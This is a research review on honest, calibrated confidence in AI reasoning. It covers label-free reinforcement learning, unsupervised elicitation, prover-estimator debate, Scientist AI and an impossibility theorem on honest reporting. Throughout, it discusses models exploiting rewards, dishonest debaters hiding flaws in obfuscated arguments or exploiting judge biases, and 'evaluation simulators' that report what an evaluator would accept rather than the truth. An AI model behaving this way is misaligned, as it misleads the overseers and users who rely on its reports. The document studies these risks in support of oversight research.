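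Longer reasoning can contain useful explanation rather than padding. Qwen2.5-3B wrote longer reasoning after training with the changing scorer than after training on true answers. A check of ten questions showed that, during training on programming problems, the model first learned to write valid code and then began to explain its approach before coding. Accuracy also rose, but the researchers did not test whether the added reasoning steps were true.

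Training for certainty may also remove signs of doubt. He et al. cite earlier work finding that low-entropy training eventually suppresses transitional words that support reasoning. Without these words, readers have fewer clues about where the model was unsure. These experiments rewarded whole responses, so they don't show how rewarding individual steps would change the text.

### Warning signs during training

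The failures suggest several things to monitor:

| Warning sign | Are true labels needed? | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes become less accurate | Yes | Wrong answers are reinforcing themselves |
| The reward rises but accuracy doesn't | Yes | The model is exploiting the reward |
| Attempts at a question become nearly identical | No | Agreement is losing its value as a confidence |
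| Responses suddenly become much shorter or longer | No | The model is cutting or padding its text |
| Phrases repeat, or extra solved problems appear | No | The model is adding text that is easy to predict |

Warning signs that can be detected without labels can also appear in successful training. A run by He and colleagues on 32 problems quickly reached near-total agreement without collapsing, and Intuitor's responses grew longer as accuracy improved. A few hundred labelled questions are therefore worth keeping out of training. With 200, the standard error of an accuracy estimate is at most 3.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a serious decline. The same questions can be used to check whether average confidence is rising faster than accuracy.

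He and colleagues also propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They define collapse as the step at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1%. Reward accuracy compares the model's self-generated rewards with rewards based on true answers, so calculating it requires those answers, although they say the measure needs no true labels.

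### Choosing labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses agreement between the labels of different claims instead of repeated answers to one question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of true-or-false labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set is:

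α × Σ log P(label of a claim, given the claim and all other labels) − number of contradictions

The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. If "true" consistently marks correct arithmetic, the model can work out the pattern and predict the next label. Marking every claim "true" would also be predictable, so the second term penalizes contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to one question.

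The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. Like the search for hidden step labels by Kim, Falet and colleagues, it sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score. It can also relabel claims later, so it can correct early mistakes.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels. The table gives their accuracy on new examples:

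| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark's training labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer to a trick question true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The benchmark's labels for helpfulness came from single human annotators, and ICM outperformed them. Human annotators reached only 60% on the blog posts. The maths task is the closest to judging reasoning steps, because its reference labels depend on the steps as well as the final answer. But ICM assigns true-or-false labels, and the researchers did not test whether the probabilities behind them were calibrated.

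ICM's mistakes are not random, since models learned much better from its labels than from equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors are also the ones the model is least likely to detect.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods can work. Pretraining provides the supervision, because it has already made some sets of answers more probable together than others. The paper's theorem, which covers a related method that also uses some labelled examples, favours pretrained models because they are the best available approximation to the process that generates the true answers. Where that approximation is poor, a set of labels can fit together well and still be wrong.

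Wen and colleagues labelled poems as better if they mentioned the sun, then used ICM to pick the better poem in each pair. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poetry favoured mentioning the sun.

### When another pattern is easier to find than truth

A method may also pick up a pattern that is more salient to the model than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with political statements that had separate, uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, the answers from every method except a combination of many probes matched political leaning better than accuracy.

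The researchers did not test ICM itself. They used a method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. In this method, the model labels some examples and then uses those labels in its prompt for the next round. They also tested several probes that learn without labels. In a separate test on online comments, only the prompting method followed the prompt instead of a more noticeable feature, so ICM may not share every failure.

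Opinions in the prompt caused similar trouble. On pairs of right and wrong maths solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. A confident tone in a reasoning trace could have the same effect as the character's opinion.

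Most steps in a trace are true, which also makes it harder to train a probe without labels. Two kinds of unsupervised probe did significantly worse when all their training examples were correct maths solutions than when half were. In a test on computer commands, 99% of the training examples were safe, and no unsupervised method separated safe commands from malicious ones with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

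Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no agreed truth value. A good method would give the opinions similar, intermediate scores and the maths solutions very high or very low ones, so almost all the variation in scores would come from the maths. For every method without labels from the task itself, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation, even though some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. A very high or low score therefore doesn't show that a claim has a definite answer. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes helped with these problems but did not reliably solve them.

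## Getting honest probabilities for claims nobody can check

A model might argue that a large program has no security flaws, or that a new policy would lower unemployment, when nobody can check the conclusion or the steps leading to it. We then have no labels to compare its confidences with, but we can still ask that each confidence match what the model believes, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy. If the model has worked out more than its users have, honest confidences would give users some of that knowledge.

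### True reports and honest reports

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the model considers no other answer more likely, given its picture of the world and what it has observed.

One of their examples is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules an accurate report, so his call is also honest but not truthful. A call may also be truthful but dishonest, as when a referee makes a call he doesn't believe, to please the crowd, and turns out to be right.

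Honesty and calibration can likewise conflict. If a model believes each of a set of claims with probability 0.9 but only 60% of them are true, reporting 0.9 would be honest but badly calibrated, while reporting 0.6 would be calibrated but dishonest. Friedl and colleagues define honesty only for best guesses, so "true" is an honest answer whether the model's probability is 0.51 or 0.99. An honest confidence has to match the model's probability.

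Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers coincide when a model observes enough to settle the question and its picture of the world is accurate enough. In that case, rewarding correct answers also rewards honest ones. But a trainer can reward correct answers only on questions whose answers the trainer can find out.

### What a trainer can reward

Suppose a model answers questions about weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The trainer can compare an answer about temperature with the report. If nobody measured sunshine, the trainer can only reward answers about sunshine for matching the trainer's own guess. The model may guess better, even from the same reports, but the reward can't depend on a fact the trainer doesn't observe.

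A proper scoring rule doesn't ensure honest probabilities when nobody can check the claim. Suppose a model believes that a step is true with probability 0.3, but expects a reviewer to accept it with probability 0.8. If the trainer computes the Brier score from the reviewer's verdict, the model's expected loss is 0.41 for reporting 0.3 and only 0.16 for reporting 0.8. The rule therefore rewards the model for reporting the probability that the reviewer will accept the step, rather than the probability that the step is true.

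Random mistakes by the reviewer do less harm than predictable ones, because a correction for known error rates can remove the effect of random mistakes on the average score. That correction can't undo the shift from 0.3 to 0.8 unless the trainer knows which claims fool the reviewer.

### Prover-estimator debate

Debate is a way to get useful verdicts from a judge who can't check a whole argument. In its recursive form, one AI system splits a claim into smaller ones, and an opponent picks the one that seems wrong. The two repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to check.

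Under this scheme, a dishonest system can hide its mistake. Suppose it claims that a large number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. Both systems can tell from a fast test that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. But finding the false one would require factoring the number, which may be far beyond either system's ability. Arguments like this, with a flaw that neither side can locate, are called obfuscated arguments.

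Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's job. It no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. A model called the prover says whether the main claim is true. A second model, the estimator, gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
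3. The prover splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
4. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that as the current claim. When the claim is small enough, a human judge decides whether it is true.

The prover gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's probability. After that, its average reward in each round is:

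weight × direction × (probability implied by the subclaims − estimate for the current claim)

The direction is 1 if the prover's answer was "too low", −1 if it was "too high" and 0 if it was "about right". In the last round, the judge's verdict (1 or 0) replaces the implied probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose the main claim is that a program handles dates correctly, and the prover supports it with three separate tests, any two of which would be enough. The claim is true, but the estimator gives it a probability of only 0.4, which the prover labels "too low". If the estimator then gives each test 0.9, these estimates imply a probability of 0.97 for the main claim, and the prover earns 0.57 times the weight. To stay consistent with 0.4, the estimator would instead have to give each test about 0.43. In that case, the prover picks a test and again labels the estimate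 "too low". The judge finds that the program passes the test, so the prover earns 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 times the weight of the last round.

The weights rise steeply from round to round, so one late gain outweighs all earlier losses. With the main theorem's settings and a tolerance of 0.1 for errors in the estimates, each round counts 80 times as much as the one before.

Suppose the prover defends the false claim that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten intervals. Exactly one interval contains a factor, but neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks an interval and labels the estimate "too low", it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth. Its average gain is zero, so the estimator can avoid losing on average without factoring the number.

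If the prover could recognise a type of claim that the estimator rates at 0.9 but that is true only 60% of the time, it could pick those claims and gain by saying "too high". A good estimator therefore has to be calibrated on every group of claims that the prover can recognise. Its estimates may still be wrong in ways that neither model can detect.

### Why the argument has to be stable

An honest prover can still lose if small errors in the subclaims add up to a large error in the main claim. Suppose a true claim depends on 1,000 subclaims, all of which must be true, and the estimator again starts by giving the main claim a probability of 0.4. It can stay consistent by giving each subclaim 0.9991, since 0.9991^1000 is about 0.4. Its error is 0.6 on the main claim but less than 0.001 on each subclaim. The next round counts 80 times as much, but the error is over 600 times smaller, so the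 prover gains little by exposing it.

The theorem rules out such arguments with a stability condition. If every subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the main claim's probability must change by less than ρ × ε, where ρ is below 1. Here are three arguments with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, so the main claim may change by less than 0.05. All the subclaims are true, but the estimator gives each a probability of 0.91:

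| Main claim holds if | Probability of main claim | Change from 1 | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten subclaims are true | 0.39 | 0.61 | No |
| Both of two subclaims are true | 0.83 | 0.17 | No |
| At least two of three subclaims are true | 0.98 | 0.02 | Yes |

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary for general readers, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe a stable argument as one in which 90% confidence in each subclaim might justify 95% confidence in the main claim. The subclaims then work like separate pieces of evidence. In a typical reasoning trace, by contrast, each calculation uses the result of the one before, so a single mistake can ruin the answer.

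Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument can be made stable if each small judgement in it has enough independent evidence. A majority vote over the evidence then replaces the single judgement. But the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent, so the judge would need some other way to find out. If three pieces of evidence are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases when their errors are independent, and in 10% when they always fail together.

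### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has one part for honest provers and one for dishonest ones. Let n be the length of the question in bits.

- If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable, its expected reward is at least (1 − ε) ÷ n, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below (its share of correct answers) ÷ n, plus a small margin η. This holds even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated.

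For a question of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.1, an honest prover earns at least 0.0009, while a prover that answers 60% of questions correctly earns at most 0.0006 plus η. Training can therefore favour correct answers, but the signal is weak and takes on the order of n debates to detect. In a suitable equilibrium, where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover answers more than 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly, or more than 80% when ε = 0.05.

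The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that depends on q, the number of subclaims per round. Part of this factor is 2^(2q), which is 64 for three subclaims and about a million for ten. The factor doesn't grow with the length of the question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the estimator as efficient. But the theorem also lets q grow quickly as ε shrinks. If the full argument has length n² and ε is 0.1, the formula for q gives about 12,800 subclaims, leaving out constant factors. 2^(2q) is then 2^25,600, which is far beyond any computer. The proof also doesn't show that training would find a good estimator. It shows only that one exists, by constructing it with a procedure that nobody can run because it needs the true answers at every step.

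Both models also need access to the same knowledge. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the summary, says in a discussion below it that a stronger or very different prover could make arguments that the estimator can't defend against. Peer prediction has nearly the opposite requirement, because it works best when the models make different mistakes.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the paper's mathematics in the same discussion. But she wrote that the result shouldn't change anyone's view much on whether such arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into parts. She also found the title somewhat misleading.

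Barnes's reason is that one could always avoid being fooled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting the good arguments that look similar. The new protocol accepts them only if they are stable, and she points out that this excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct. She says it also doesn't solve the examples in her original post.

Irving agreed. He and Brown-Cohen write in their summary that the paper leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, thought the result should still matter to most people who know about the problem. Many of them may not have realised that obfuscation only has to stop good arguments from winning, even if bad ones don't win either.

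People disagree mostly because they started with different beliefs. Someone who feared that an obfuscated argument would always beat an honest opponent has reason to be reassured, but someone who hoped to get high, justified confidences for long chains of reasoning does not. In the examples above, the protocol gives the estimator no strong reason to raise its probability of 0.4 for a true claim that rests on 1,000 necessary steps.

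Barnes sees two ways forward. Obfuscated arguments may turn out to be rare, or someone may find a protocol for determining whether the models could find a flaw if one existed. A mathematician can often tell at once that a proposed lemma is wrong, so a long proof may be trustworthy even though it is unstable. Pfau suggests testing how often stable arguments exist by asking questions such as "does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the models can see the proof and the judge can't. Irving thinks most later experiments were too weak to detect the problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving call designing a working training setup the biggest open empirical question for prover-estimator debate.

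### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero and several universities propose a different approach, called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true, with no judge rating its answers.

The main idea is to separate what people say from what is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so its probabilities describe what someone would write next. Scientist AI's training data would instead present measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts, and everything else as communications with a source and date. For example, the record "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is true even though the society's claim is false.

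For each recorded claim X, the model also has to consider the hidden variable "X is true" as a possible explanation of why someone said it. Latent Veracity Inference treats the truth of reasoning steps as hidden in a similar way, but it needs the correct final answer. Scientist AI would use all its records as evidence. The target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of X after taking the data into account:

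odds of X after the data = odds of X before × P(data if X is true) ÷ P(data if X is false)

The right confidence in a claim depends on why its sources agree. Suppose claim X has a prior probability of 0.5 and three articles assert it. Each article would assert X with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the articles are independent, the odds are (0.8 ÷ 0.3)³ ≈ 19 to 1, or a probability of 0.95. If all three copied one press release, they count as one source, and the probability is 0.73.

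A second component, the Explainer, would propose hidden statements that matter for a question, such as "the three articles rely on the same press release". The predictor would give each statement a probability and average over the possibilities. A user could read these statements to see what the confidence depends on.

The training must also never reward a prediction for its effects. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make it happen. Under the proposal, probabilities are scored only on how well they fit a fixed set of records, so the model would have no incentive to choose a number because it pleases the reader.

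### What the honesty claim assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates the posterior without any strategy. This differs from honesty as Friedl and colleagues define it, because the standard is a calculation from the prior and the data, not the model's own beliefs. It also differs from truth, since the posterior can be wrong if the data are misleading or the prior is poor. The claim rests on several assumptions:

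- The records correctly separate facts from communications, and nobody has selected them to mislead the model.
- The prior gives some weight to a correct account of how the world works, and the data contain enough information to favour it.
- Training brings the predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face.
- Hidden facts explain the data better than a model of what people say.
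- The model understands a statement such as "X is true" in the way its users intend.

The proof that the predictor will rarely be overconfident depends mostly on the third assumption. Bengio and colleagues count the predictor as overconfident if, for example, it gives a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. If the predictor is within 0.05 of the posterior on nearly every question, such cases are rare by definition. Getting that close is the difficult part, and the exact posterior is too hard to compute for comparison.

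The last two assumptions matter most for claims nobody can check. Suppose the model treats "X is true" as meaning "most experts accept X". Expert acceptance would be a very good explanation of what experts write, and a better one than the truth wherever they share a misconception. Bengio and colleagues argue that the truth is a simpler explanation overall, because a single fact can account for measurements, papers in several languages and the contradictions between them. That is plausible in chemistry, where the data include many measurements. For a claim about an untried policy, the model would have to carry over the meaning of "true" from other subjects. It may not do so, since the unsupervised methods that Canavan and colleagues tested often followed political leaning instead of accuracy.

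The paper is theoretical and leaves these assumptions to be tested on future systems. It suggests comparing the model's confidence in "X" with its confidence in "someone said X", and checking whether its confidences remain consistent across paraphrases, translations and logical contradictions. These are mostly coherence checks, so a model that consistently confuses truth with expert opinion could pass many of them. A stronger test would use claims that experts got wrong and later measurements settled, and exclude those measurements from the training data.

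Several practical parts are also missing. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting the records should achieve but give no finished method for it. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists Scientist AI among its research priorities, and its *Probabilistic Methods* calls for work on choosing the prior and on comparing Scientist AI's honesty with that of existing systems. The paper also says there is no known efficient way to measure how well GFlowNets, a family of training methods central to the plan, have reached their target.

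### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues argue that training on feedback alone can't guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer who is always right during training. A model that reports its best guess about the code would get full marks, and so would one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to see, which never appears in training. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of model an evaluation simulator.

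They prove two results about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that maximizes the reward is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other questions, training may produce either an honest model or an evaluation simulator.

The proof of the second result follows the same reasoning as the code example. On the training questions, rewarding true answers favours exactly the same behaviour as rewarding answers that match the evaluator's. A model that learns to match the evaluator therefore passes every test in training, but becomes dishonest as soon as the evaluator starts to make mistakes.

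The theorem assumes what Friedl and colleagues call indifference, which means that, as far as the developers know, training could produce any of the models that do equally well on the training questions. This premise already contains much of the conclusion, because if training could produce either an honest or a dishonest model, honesty is not certain. The theorem does not establish how likely the dishonest outcome is. It also does not cover methods that favour honest models for reasons other than their performance on the training questions, such as feedback based on a model's internal activations instead of its answers.

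The other premises mostly make the problem easier than it really is: the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, the questions are unambiguous, and the model is never wrong about what it directly observes. The first result also assumes that the model's answers affect nothing except its reward.

Friedl and colleagues' argument is about best guesses, but it also applies to confidences. If the evaluator judges every training claim correctly, a model gets the same Brier score whether it reports the probability that a claim is true or the probability that the evaluator will accept it. We therefore can't tell from a low Brier score on checkable claims which of the two the model has learned to report.

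### How each proposal tries to avoid the theorem

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, is also an author of the Scientist AI paper. The table compares the theorem's main premises with the two proposals:

| Premise | Prover-estimator debate | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator rewards answers that match its best guess | The judge decides only a small part of each claim | The model learns from fixed records, without verdicts on its answers |
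| The evaluator makes mistakes on some questions outside training | The theorem assumes that the judge is right about the smallest claims | There is no evaluator, but the records can mislead |
| Training may produce any model that does equally well in training | Still applies to new kinds of question | Only the posterior gets the best possible score |

Debate tries to reduce the number of questions on which a judge can be fooled, which requires that the judge can check small claims and that the protocol works. Predictable human errors would undermine this. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the summary, asked what would happen if people always found claims with positive wording more probable. The prover could then word its claims to exploit that bias. Irving answered that such biases can make the whole scheme unsafe before the details of the debate matter, although some protocols may withstand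 some types of error.

The debate theorem also covers only average performance on the type of question used in training. Two provers could do equally well on those questions and behave differently on others. Users could run a new debate for every new question, but the payoff would be related to correctness only on average, so it wouldn't be a reliable verdict on that question. As Barnes notes, a model may also contain knowledge that it can't support with an argument people can follow, and debate can't bring out that knowledge.

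Scientist AI challenges the premise that training is indifferent between two predictors that agree on every record but differ about a hidden claim. It requires a training objective that only the posterior minimizes, over all the statements in the model's range, including those with no label. Two such predictors could then not both get the best score, so training would no longer be indifferent between them if the objective worked in practice. But the objective can only select the posterior's answer, and whether that answer is about the truth or about expert opinion depends on the assumptions about meaning.

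Bengio and colleagues say that their design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge. The Explainer has to state the hidden claims behind a prediction in words, and training penalizes statements whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. The network could still encode beliefs that never appear in its statements. They argue that their safety case still holds, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. That argument doesn't address an isolated error in the confidence assigned to one reasoning step.
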